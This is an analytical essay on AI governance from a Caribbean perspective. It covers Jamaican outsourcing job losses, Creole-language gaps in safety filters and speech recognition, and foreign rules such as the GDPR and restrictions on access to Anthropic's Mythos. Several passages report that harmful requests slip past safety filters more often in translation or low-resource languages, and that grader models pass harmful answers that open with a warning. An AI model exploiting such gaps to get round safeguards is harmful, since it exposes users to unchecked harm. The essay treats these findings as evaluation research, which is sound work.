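Barbados, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago are also high-income and English-speaking, yet researchers rarely study them, so "high-income and English-language" does not quite describe the bias. These countries lack large universities, big national surveys and companies that share data. The Task Force reports that the main public sources on AI computing power group all but a few leading economies into one residual category, so readers cannot identify any Caribbean state. It argues that being left out of a ranking may do more harm than ranking low, since investors and officials can at least respond to a low score.

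More seats for poorer countries would not quickly correct this. Only fifteen of the forty panel members come from Western countries, even when Poland and Latvia are counted as Western, but the panel still had to summarise the studies that existed. Broadening that evidence would require years of survey work in places like Kingston and Port-au-Prince, and funding to carry it out.

### Which harms count as safety

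AI safety in the narrow sense deals with dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI that escapes human control. The broad sense covers any harm from AI. Researchers in the United States and Britain did much to establish the narrow sense, and the British government built the Bletchley summit around it. Despite this origin, the narrow sense is relevant to the Caribbean too, because an engineered pandemic that started with help from an AI model would also reach Bridgetown.

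The documents don't divide neatly between the two senses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which the countries at Bletchley commissioned, reviews the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI with input from more than 100 experts. Only three of the eight risk areas it covers are narrow ones: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control over AI. Labour-market effects are among the other five. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's strategy puts unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI under "structural risks". Ramlal is therefore not alone in his concerns, but he wants to include them in the definition of safety, whereas the African Union only calls them risks.

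Of Ramlal's three examples, cultural loss comes closest to ordinary safety work, because an evaluator can ask a model about Carnival or a Vodou ceremony and see whether the answer is wrong or insulting. Emigration fits less well. Skilled people were leaving the Caribbean long before chatbots, and Ramlal's main point seems to be that a region without specialists can't check the systems it buys. That is a reason to treat keeping specialists as a condition for safety, but not to count emigration as a harm that AI causes. Job losses are the hardest of the three, and Jamaica has the most relevant figures.

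### Jamaica's outsourcing jobs

Workers in Jamaica's outsourcing industry answer phones, process data and do administrative work, mainly for North American companies. Ramlal warned in February 2025 that chatbots could replace call-centre workers in the region. The Caribbean AI Task Force put the Jamaican industry at about 60,000 jobs in its July 2026 report.

That figure was already out of date. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the industry association's latest census found 40,000 jobs, down from 60,000 a few years earlier. An opinion article published a week before that report, Jamaica Gleaner's *It's Time to Change the Narrative and Renew Public-Private Partnership* (2026), still gave 50,000. Later that month, a letter writer complained in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that the government's and the industry's figures differ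 by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs, depending on the period.

Even the lower estimates of job losses are large for a country of Jamaica's size. Jamaica had 1,389,400 people in work in January 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Labour Market Shift*), so 20,000 jobs are about 1.4 percent of the total. The same share of American employment would be more than two million jobs.

Yoni Epstein, the association's new president, told the newspaper that AI was not among the causes. He blamed low productivity, the difficulty of recruiting when unemployment is low, and Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025. His predecessor, Wayne Sinclair, gave a similar account in Jamaica Gleaner's *Global services workforce in decline* (2026) and also cited rising costs. The hurricane hit just as companies would have been hiring for Thanksgiving and Christmas, and some clients moved their work abroad. Most of the decline came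 from companies shrinking or losing individual contracts rather than leaving Jamaica.

In Jamaica Gleaner's *BPO Transition* (2026), the business columnist Yaneek Page points out that Epstein, who founded and runs one of the island's largest outsourcing firms, has every reason to reassure clients. Page argues that AI is causing the squeeze. Page accepts that some contracts went to human agents in Guatemala, Colombia and the Philippines, but argues that AI reduced or reorganised the budgets for human support that all these countries compete for, and that Jamaica then lost out because of its weaknesses. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is weak because Page relies on a consultancy's forecast of savings and a survey by Salesforce, which sells AI agents.

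The timing of the job losses helps a little in identifying their cause. Page cites estimates of a fall from about 62,000 jobs to under 50,000 in two years. Williams (2026), in *Jamaica Call Center Sector Sheds US$220M, 5,000 Jobs*, puts the loss in the year to March 2026 at about 5,000 and attributes it to AI, local costs and the return of work to clients' home countries. If the two estimates come from the same series, about 7,000 jobs were lost before that year began, at least six months before Hurricane Melissa. The hurricane can't explain those earlier losses, but low productivity or AI could.

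None of these accounts separates the jobs lost to software from the jobs moved to Guatemala. Jamaica's best-known example of AI harm is therefore still unproven, for lack of the kind of study that the UN panel found missing outside rich countries. The industry's plans suggest that it expects AI to matter from now on. *BPO leaders bullish despite decline in employment numbers* (Hines, 2026) reported that by October industry leaders were arguing that Jamaica could return to US$1 billion in annual earnings only by moving beyond call centres and embracing AI.

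That may protect the earnings but not the workers. Gyles (2026), in *As BPO contracts, workers must prepare for change*, points out that a 30-year-old call-centre worker can't switch to data analytics during a layoff, because retraining takes money and a lot of time. The first phase of the industry's skills council trained about 2,000 people, according to Sinclair, and focused on supervisors and managers.

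If chatbots did take all 20,000 jobs, a safety institute testing them would find nothing wrong, because they would be answering customers politely and accurately. The harm would come from how well they worked, so no filter or shutdown switch would help. Workers would need retraining, unemployment benefits and perhaps a tax on the money saved, and the people with expertise in these measures work in labour ministries.

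Ramlal's case for an international response still holds. The chatbot might run on a server in Virginia and serve customers in Ohio. It would never enter the Jamaican market, so a Jamaican AI law would have nothing to regulate. The company that saves money and the worker who loses a job are under different governments, and only one of those governments can tax the savings. Job losses of this kind belong in an international agreement, though it is much less obvious that it should be a safety agreement.

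### Whether a wider meaning weakens work on catastrophe

People who work on catastrophic risk have good reason to resist Ramlal's definition. Few specialists can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a safety institute that must also cover jobs, culture and emigration will have less time for such tests. A company could call its training grants "safety spending" while neglecting the security of its models. Governments that might agree on limits for dangerous systems could disagree over labour policy and reach no agreement. A catastrophe would also harm the countries that asked for a wider agenda. The United Nations panel warns that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that poorer countries are especially vulnerable to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage.

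The summits give this worry some support. The Paris meeting paid less attention to frontier risks than Bletchley had, but it shifted towards investment and adoption, which did little for Jamaican call-centre workers. Commercial ambition may draw more attention away from catastrophic risks than concern about unemployment does.

Supporters of the wider meaning can also argue that it wins allies. A treaty on dangerous AI would need many governments to sign and enforce it, and a minister who faces layoffs this year has little reason to spend effort on a forum that considers layoffs outside its scope. There is some evidence that people can hold both concerns at once. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about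 catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. However, the experiments did not test whether attention to present harms distracts from catastrophe, which is the question here, and they measured opinions, not budgets. The participants were also, again, from rich, English-speaking countries.

The objection is right about institutions, because testing a model for its ability to assist an attack is a specialised job, and a public institute should be free to do it without also running an employment policy. But the reply is right that an international agreement can cover both subjects, in separate chapters with separate experts and funding, much as trade agreements have chapters on farming and on patents. This would give Ramlal most of what he wants except the word "safety". He might fairly answer that the word matters, because it attracts funding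 and heads of government, while "development" often gets a junior minister.

Caribbean people also worry about catastrophe in the narrow sense. Jamaica's oldest newspaper took up the subject in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives and the company's chief executive called for slower progress. The Jamaica Gleaner's editorial *Regulating AI* (2026) described fears of machines that surpass human beings and argued that self-regulation by companies was not enough. It rejected the idea that these were matters for rich countries alone. It urged Jamaica to start its own debate at once, favored a joint CARICOM approach to rules, and called on Andrew Wheatley, the responsible minister, to widen the national task force's mandate and publish an account of its work.

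The editorial's warnings came from people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where most of the knowledge about frontier models is. One editorial can't represent the views of the region, but it does count against the idea that rich countries worry about extinction and poor ones worry about jobs. Jamaica has both worries, and so far it has no independent way to check what the companies tell it about either.

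## How missing languages become safety failures

Jamaica can't easily check whether AI safeguards work in Patois. Some safeguards train the model to refuse dangerous requests, while others are separate filters that scan messages for threats, fraud or abuse. Both kinds depend on the system understanding what people write or say. Ramlal warns that scarce Creole data can weaken these safeguards, but doesn't explain how this happens technically.

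### From scarce data to a missed warning

*TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) presents a design for software to help Caribbean emergency dispatchers. One of its sample calls is "Pickney dem trap inna di fire", Patois for "Children are trapped in the fire". A Jamaican understands it at once, but software can go wrong at almost every stage of processing it.

Patois is mainly a spoken language, so language models have little written Patois to train on. The Creole text that researchers have collected also tends to be unusual. An inventory in *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022) includes text messages from the disaster response in Haiti. Clervilsson and Guo (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, note that some other Haitian collections rely heavily on biblical texts, or on medical conversations from after the 2010 earthquake. A model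 can learn a good deal of grammar from the Bible, but it won't learn how a loan shark threatens someone by text. Adding information from related languages such as English or French doesn't necessarily help either. *On Language Models for Creoles* (2021) found that models did best with ordinary training on the Creole alone.

Inconsistent spelling divides this small supply further. A Jamaican might write "pickney", "pickni" or "pikni", and a model needs enough examples of each to connect them. Speakers also live on many islands, as Ramlal points out, and their dialects differ. Haitian Creole and Saint Lucian Kwéyòl both grew out of French, but the usual word for children is "timoun" in Haiti and "timanmay" in Saint Lucia. Haitian text is therefore only partly useful for a model used in Saint Lucia.

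Language models cut text into tokens, which are chunks of letters that were common in the training data. "Children" is usually a single token, while "pickney" may break into two or three fragments that mean nothing by themselves. According to *Kakugo* (2026), this often makes generating the same paragraph slower and more expensive in a low-resource language (one with little digitised text or speech). The fragments probably also make meaning harder to learn, since the model has to piece each word together from few examples.

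Filters are trained on examples of harmful and harmless messages, most of which are in English. In early tests for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a freely available filter, harmful requests got through much more often in translation than in English. Adding translations of only the harmful examples led the filter to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Balancing harmful and harmless examples in every language solved the problem, but that is hard to do for a language with hardly any labelled text.

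A good test would reveal these weaknesses, but developers test mainly in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that filters scored highest in English, where the best scored above 97 out of 100. It calls such results a "deceptive ceiling". A company that looks only at the English score would see no reason to delay a release in Jamaica.

Failures like these have contributed to serious harm elsewhere. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which found that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. The paper also cites Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation systems failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. In both places, the people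 most at risk spoke the languages that the systems handled worst. There is no record of harm on that scale in the Caribbean.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of harmful messages in English and 70 percent in a Creole, and that people send 1,000 harmful messages in each language.

| | English | Creole |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
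| Caught | 950 | 700 |
| Missed | 50 | 300 |

If a company catches 95 percent of harmful messages in other languages but 70 percent in a Creole, the share that gets through is six times as large in the Creole. The company might never notice, because if only one in a thousand harmful messages on its platform is in the Creole, its overall catch rate is 94.975 percent, which rounds to 95.

The company could lower the filter's threshold for blocking Creole messages. Suppose this raises the Creole catch rate to 95 percent, but also raises the share of harmless Creole messages that the filter blocks from 1 percent to 5 percent. If people send 100,000 harmless Creole messages, the filter would stop 250 more harmful messages but also block 4,000 more harmless ones.

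Real filters show gaps of a similar size. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a multilingual filter, tested on 17 languages, missed 4.6 percent of harmful AI responses in English and 22.2 percent in Hindi. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and far more written text than any Caribbean Creole.

### What researchers have measured in the Caribbean

Creole languages had no broad set of shared tests until a large group of researchers released CreoleVal in 2023. It covers eight language tasks, such as reading comprehension, and up to 28 Creoles, though not every task covers every Creole. *Kreyòl-MT* (2024) assembled translations for 41 Creoles, *Guylingo* (2024) collected Guyanese Creole, and *DialUp!* (2025) tested translation for the Creoles of Saint Lucia, Guadeloupe and Martinique, among others. In 2026 the main machine-translation conference, WMT, had a Creole track. One entry, *The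 University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission* (2026), dealt with Creoles of the Pacific, where small island states have much the same problem.

Even a test in the right language may have little to do with the place where people speak it. *EnDive* (2025) tests language models on English dialects and includes Jamaican Patois. One of its Patois sentences is about the people "weh live inna Lawton Park" and their zip code, 98199, which is in Seattle.

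The clearest numbers come from speech recognition. Madden, Stone and colleagues at the Jamaica Artificial Intelligence Association in Kingston tested speech recognisers on Jamaican songs in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025). They used 5,110 half-minute clips transcribed by hand, 42.58 hours in all, and measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words. OpenAI's Whisper Large had an error rate of 89 percent on the songs, against about 5 percent on standard English. After training on 40 hours of the songs, the medium-sized version of Whisper had an error rate of 30 percent, and even the tiny version, about fifty times smaller than Whisper Large, reached 70 percent.

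They also fitted a formula to their results:

error rate = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

M is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers the model learns) and D is the number of hours of training audio. By this formula, doubling the audio cuts errors by about 17 percent, and halving errors takes about thirteen times as much audio. Doubling the model's size helps almost as much as doubling the audio, so Galbraith and colleagues go too far when they cite the formula as proof that data matters more than size. The formula is only a rough guide, because Madden and colleagues tried just three amounts of audio, all between 20 and 40 hours.

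The 89 percent error rate comes from singing over instruments, which is harder to transcribe than speech, so comparing it with 5 percent on English exaggerates the difference between the languages. Galbraith and colleagues repeat the figure as if it applied to Patois in general, but it is not evidence that a recogniser would get nine words in ten wrong in an ordinary phone call.

Galbraith and colleagues cite research suggesting that people under stress shift towards their dominant way of speaking. A Jamaican who speaks standard English at the office may report a flood in Patois, so the software would be least reliable in emergencies, when callers most need it. Their design therefore sends a call straight to a human dispatcher if the transcript looks unreliable and the voice sounds distressed. This is sensible, but they have not yet tested it on real Caribbean emergency calls.

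Speech recognisers such as Whisper also "regularly fail for Caribbean accents" in English, according to Zindi's *Caribbean Voices AI Hackathon by UWI AI Innovation Centre* (2025). The contest gave programmers in the region 28,000 clips of about thirty seconds each, or more than 230 hours. The recordings come from an archive that the BBC Caribbean Service donated to the University of the West Indies (UWI) after the service went off the air (Zindi, 2025). UWI is also developing a reading tutor for primary schools in Trinidad and Jamaica that should recognise local accents. A tutor that couldn't might give a poor mark to a child in Port of Spain who read a page perfectly.

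For Haitian Creole, the best-documented risk is in medicine. Medical Xpress (2024) reported on a study comparing machine and professional translations of the instructions American hospitals give families when a child goes home. Potentially dangerous errors appeared in 33.3 percent of ChatGPT's Haitian Creole translations, 23.3 percent of Google Translate's and 8.3 percent of the professionals'. In Spanish and Portuguese, both tools did about as well as the professionals. Current models probably translate Haitian Creole much better than the ChatGPT of 2024. But other languages show a similar gap. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* found errors that could affect a patient's care in 7 percent of AI-translated sections in Spanish and 92 percent in Somali.

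None of these Caribbean tests measures whether a system recognises a threat, a scam or a person in danger. Recent results of any kind are hard to find for Papiamento.

### Errors of language and errors of culture

A system makes a linguistic error when it misinterprets the words. Galbraith and colleagues give another sample call, "mi granmodda drop dung an she nah move", meaning the caller's grandmother has collapsed and isn't moving. "Dung" is Patois for "down". A filter that treats the word as English might classify the message as a remark about manure and ignore it.

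In a cultural misreading, the system gets every word right but misses what the speaker means. At a Jamaican dancehall session, people shout "More fire!" to urge on a performer. A filter could translate that correctly and still report the crowd for encouraging arson. More Patois vocabulary wouldn't prevent this error, though it would help in the grandmother's case.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that missed harm and false alarms often have the same cause, which is that systems classify a message by its wording instead of by what the sender is doing. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of similar-looking sentences, one hateful and one harmless. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling them apart. They also found that if only false alarms are counted, the language a system handles worst can appear to get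 the fairest treatment, because a filter that can barely process a language raises few false alarms in it.

Clervilsson and Guo looked for cultural misreadings in Haitian Creole. Four native speakers helped them compile lists of Haitian foods, festivals, musicians, writers, heroes and places. The researchers then gave two models from the French company Mistral fill-in-the-blank sentences, ten times each. One sentence had a blank for soup joumou, the pumpkin soup that Haitian households cook on 1 January to celebrate independence. The medium-sized model did fairly well on music groups and writers but often misidentified festivals. Overall, it did better on French culture than on Haitian culture.

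The researchers also had the model write stories in Haitian Creole about people with Haitian or French names. A Haitian called Wilson washes with water from a container and puts on a worn-out shirt and broken shoes. A Frenchman called Hugo wakes with a slight headache after watching a film on his sofa and drinks black coffee. The model tended to describe Haitian characters as hardworking and resilient, and French ones as thoughtful and independent. "Resilient" is a compliment, but a Haitian teenager who asks for ten stories and gets ten about surviving poverty learns that the model associates people like her with hardship. The evidence is limited, since the same model wrote the stories and picked out the adjectives for the analysis.

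The two kinds of error can be hard to separate. The models often named real Haitian places in French instead of Creole, and the test could count these answers as mistakes even though only the language of the name was wrong.

### Which languages the safety institutes test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the international network of AI safety institutes. Singapore's institute ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, crime and copyright, and human reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers passed, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results were generally slightly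 worse in other languages than in English, but on privacy, English did worse than several of them.

The institutes also had a third model grade the answers to see whether a machine could replace the reviewers. Its grades differed from theirs on 18.9 percent of the answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which the model graded as acceptable. Automatic grading would be the cheapest way to test small languages, but on this evidence, a test in Patois would still need people who speak it.

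Such testing would also need people who know the local law and customs. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about breaching copyright was useless because it involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Vij and colleagues conclude that testers should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

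The institutes chose languages in which they had fluent speakers and linguistic expertise, so membership affects which languages get tested. Kenya belongs to the network, and the list included Kiswahili. It included no Caribbean Creole, and no independent Caribbean state is a member. France could in principle have proposed Guadeloupean or Martinican Creole, which many of its citizens speak, but of these three languages only French was on the list.

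Membership in the network has limits too. A later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). But Singapore and Britain led the work, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues found a similar division of labour in all three of the network's published joint tests. It is unclear whether Kenya could repeat the tests by itself when a new model comes out.

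### Whether newer models will close the gap anyway

An optimist could argue, with good evidence, that companies are already fixing this without a new treaty or wider representation in rule-making. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) found that the gap in refusals between high- and low-resource languages has largely closed in frontier models, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Filters are improving too. Multilingual training reduced the harmful responses missed by the *HaloGuard 2.0* filter from 1,531 to 360. *IndicGuard* (2026), a filter for Indian languages, scored only about 0.01 lower in those languages than in English on a 0-to-1 scale, although harms specific to Indian culture remained harder to detect. Translation is spreading to far smaller languages, as the title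 of *Omnilingual MT: Machine Translation for 1,600 Languages* (2026) indicates. The Jamaican researchers reduced errors from 89 to 30 percent with 40 hours of music.

But most of this progress is in languages much larger than any in the Caribbean. The low-resource languages in *ROK-FORTRESS* were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each with tens of millions of speakers or more, while Saint Lucian Kwéyòl has a few hundred thousand at most. More capable systems don't always narrow the gap. Sabadin and colleagues found that such systems improved in nine of eleven languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. The larger of the two Mistral models gave appropriate Haitian answers less often than the medium one, though two models from one company aren't enough to establish a trend.

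Haitian Creole, with more than 13 million speakers, will probably benefit soon, and Jamaican Patois may follow. It is hard to say whether the smaller Creoles will benefit, because there are no safety tests that would show whether a new model had improved in them.

Even if the next model understands Patois as well as English, somebody still has to decide how strict a filter should be, and whether stopping 250 more harmful messages is worth blocking 4,000 harmless ones. At present the company decides, and Jamaicans have no formal say. The company could also undo the improvement in its next update without anyone in Kingston finding out. A law requiring testing before public use would do little for Patois speakers until somebody wrote a test in Patois. Writing a test is much cheaper than building a model, whoever owns the data. Clervilsson and Guo compiled their lists for Haitian Creole with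 four native speakers, whom one of the two researchers found through personal contacts.

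## Being bound by rules one did not help to write

The company that decides how strictly a filter treats Patois gives Jamaicans no formal say. Whether it wrongs them depends on an argument behind most calls for wider participation in AI governance:

1. Rules made elsewhere bind states and people who had no part in making them.
2. Anyone whom a rule binds or affects has a claim to take part in making it.
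3. The rule-makers therefore wrong everyone they bind or affect but leave out.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But "bind" can mean anything from a legal duty to a lack of alternatives, and a "claim to take part" can mean a vote or only a chance to be heard.

### How foreign rules reach the Caribbean

The Caribbean AI Task Force contrasts rule-makers with rule-takers, which are states that must adapt to systems and regulations that outsiders designed. Foreign rules reach Caribbean states by at least six routes.

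| Route | How it works | What a state loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Trade agreements | A government accepts duties on data or technical rules in return for market access | Market access, or a legal dispute |
| Data-transfer conditions | The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it has not approved | Contracts to process Europeans' data, or time and money spent on legal paperwork |
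| Products built for the EU | A company builds one version that satisfies EU law and sells it worldwide | The product |
| Technical standards | World Trade Organization rules tell members to base regulations for goods on relevant international standards | Compatibility, and possibly a trade dispute |
| Export controls | The supplier's government forbids a sale | The buyer has nothing to refuse |
| Company terms of service | Users accept a contract that the provider can rewrite | The service |

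Only trade agreements, including the World Trade Organization's, put a legal duty on a Caribbean state itself, and its government accepted that duty by signing. The other routes work by making it disadvantageous to stay out.

A government's power to impose its rules on foreign companies depends on the size of its market. *The Structural Exclusion of Global South from AI Governance*, an opinion article in The Diplomatic Insight, argues that Europe could impose its data rules on American companies because its economy was too large for them to abandon, and that poorer countries can't do the same. But the EU's AI rules may spread less than its data rules did, because companies have sometimes released AI features later in Europe instead of changing them everywhere.

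### European data law in Barbados and Jamaica

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Barbados passed a Data Protection Act in 2019, and Jamaica passed one in 2020. Both acts borrow heavily from European law, though Jamaica's eight data protection standards also resemble the principles of a 1998 British act. Both restrict transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection and give people rights over decisions that software makes alone. A bank in Kingston that lets an AI system reject loan applications therefore already has to follow a type of rule that Europeans developed.

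The GDPR also applies directly to some Caribbean businesses. A hotel in Barbados that markets rooms to people in Germany has to follow it for those customers' data, even without an office in Europe. A Jamaican outsourcing firm that handles records for a European company takes on GDPR obligations through its contracts. If the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there freely. Otherwise, the firm and its client usually need to use contract clauses written by the Commission.

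In their 2008 trade agreement with the EU, Caribbean governments also promised to set up data protection regimes in line with high international standards within seven years. They negotiated that agreement as a group, so they helped to write this commitment, but they had no part in writing the GDPR.

The parliaments of Barbados and Jamaica were not forced to pass their data protection acts. Several CARICOM members still have no comprehensive data protection law in force, yet they trade with Europe. Barbados brought most of its act into force in 2021, and Jamaica waited until December 2023. Jamaica also makes rules for outsiders, since its act covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Jamaica.

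Barbados and Jamaica have not yet received the main reward for following Europe, a Commission decision recognising their data protection as adequate. The Commission has granted this recognition to Argentina and Uruguay but to no member of CARICOM. It decides alone and can withdraw the recognition. The two countries had a real choice, but European institutions determined the consequences of each option, so the first premise is true here only in a weak sense.

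### A company decides who gets Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had a model called Claude Mythos Preview that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Such a model can help defenders repair flaws or attackers exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organisations to secure important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

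About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government before this expansion. It also mentions conversations with governments, but the US government is the only one it names.

No small state appears among the countries known to be included in Anthropic's expansion of access to its Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants. The Financial Times obtained a list from one unnamed source, and Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats it: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand,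 South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The smallest by population is New Zealand, with more than five million people, and every CARICOM member except Haiti is smaller. The list may be incomplete, so it doesn't rule out a participant in Singapore, for example.

Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a TechCrunch report that called these countries "friendly to the U.S." Most Caribbean governments are too, so that can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic instead says it chose organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

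An attack that hit everyone in CARICOM would affect only about a sixth of 100 million people. Anthropic does not describe that figure as an entry requirement, and ranking applicants by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool. But a water company in Saint Lucia would come near the end of any such ranking, even if its failure left the whole country without water.

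The Caribbean probably still benefited. Many of the new partners maintain code that other organisations and governments rely on, so a bank in Bridgetown that uses this code can install the repairs without using Mythos, but a land registry that runs on locally written software gets no such help. It is also unclear how much the excluded organisations lost. Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain.

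Powerful institutions also had to wait for access to the model. In April, the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about it. The Federal Reserve itself then had no access for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

The gap narrowed in June, when Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Days later, on 12 June, the company switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

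The order also affected wealthy allies. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version. About two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American organisations again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026), more than 100 in all (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). In Fortune (2026), the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that when others control infrastructure, they can switch it off.

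Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable to the public. But in those weeks a foreign government took a tool away from Caribbean users, who could neither refuse nor appeal. This supports the first premise much better than the data protection laws do. By October, Anthropic itself was listing unequal access to cyber-defence tools among the risks to banks, according to Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026).

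### Who has a claim to take part

Political philosophers usually approach the second premise by asking who should have a vote. Under the *all-subjected principle*, everyone who is subject to a government's authority should have a say in its decisions. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace this second principle to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all.

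In his opening chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that the all-subjected principle supports giving votes to people outside existing electorates. Jamaicans obey Jamaican law and vote in Jamaica, but states also claim the right to punish foreigners for things they do abroad, such as counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism. Goodin concludes that a great many foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws. By the same reasoning, the Barbadian hotel owner has some claim to a say over the GDPR.

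But the all-subjected principle does little for people whom Project Glasswing left out, because Anthropic's choice of partners was not a law. The American export order was a law, but it bound the company, not the Jamaican customer who lost access. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) finds serious difficulties even in the best version of the principle and suggests treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

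The all-affected principle covers both decisions, and most contributors to Fung and Gray's edited volume extend it to companies. Goodin argues that defining electorates by territory made sense when people's most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings were with their neighbours, and that this is often no longer true. A student in Port of Spain who uses ChatGPT every day has frequent and certain dealings with a company in San Francisco, though their depth is debatable.

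In an influential 2007 article, Goodin concluded that the principle, followed consistently, means everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Fung and Gray recall that Robert Dahl, the American political scientist who popularised its modern version, saw this problem. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections. Goodin accepts one limit in *Democratically Binding* (2011), where he argues that an ideal democracy could let everyone vote but should still restrict what they vote on.

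Fung and Gray count more than a vote as influence, including the right to speak in a council and a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect outsiders. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a warning sign. If a decision harms people's important interests and those people have no influence over it, someone should find out why. It would be strange to give Saint Lucia a vote on which software companies received Mythos, but Anthropic could reasonably have been asked to publish an assessment of what its choice meant for countries without a partner, which would have been a small burden on the company.

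In *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, the legal scholar Evan Criddle suggests a different remedy, arguing that peoples have a right to determine the laws that govern them within their own territory, and that this right limits what other states may legislate for them. On this view, the EU should regulate less of what happens in Barbados instead of giving Barbadians a say in Brussels. That would help the hotel owner but not the victims of a cyberattack or a pandemic that began abroad, because in those cases the foreign government has regulated too little.

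### Power in proportion to stakes

Jamaicans and Germans may both deserve a say over an AI rule without deserving an equal say. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that power over any decision should be proportional to what each person has at stake. They define a stake as the difference that the options make to a person's flourishing, so strong feelings alone don't give someone a stake.

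They defend the proposal partly on grounds of respect, since equal votes let people who hardly care about a decision overrule people whose lives depend on it. It also gives people more control over their own lives. Their remaining argument is a short theorem about results. Let *I*ᵢ(x) measure how well person *i* fares under option x, and let *f* be a function that gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. When the group chooses between x and y, each person's vote has this weight:

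weight of person *i* = | *f*(*I*ᵢ(x)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(y)) |

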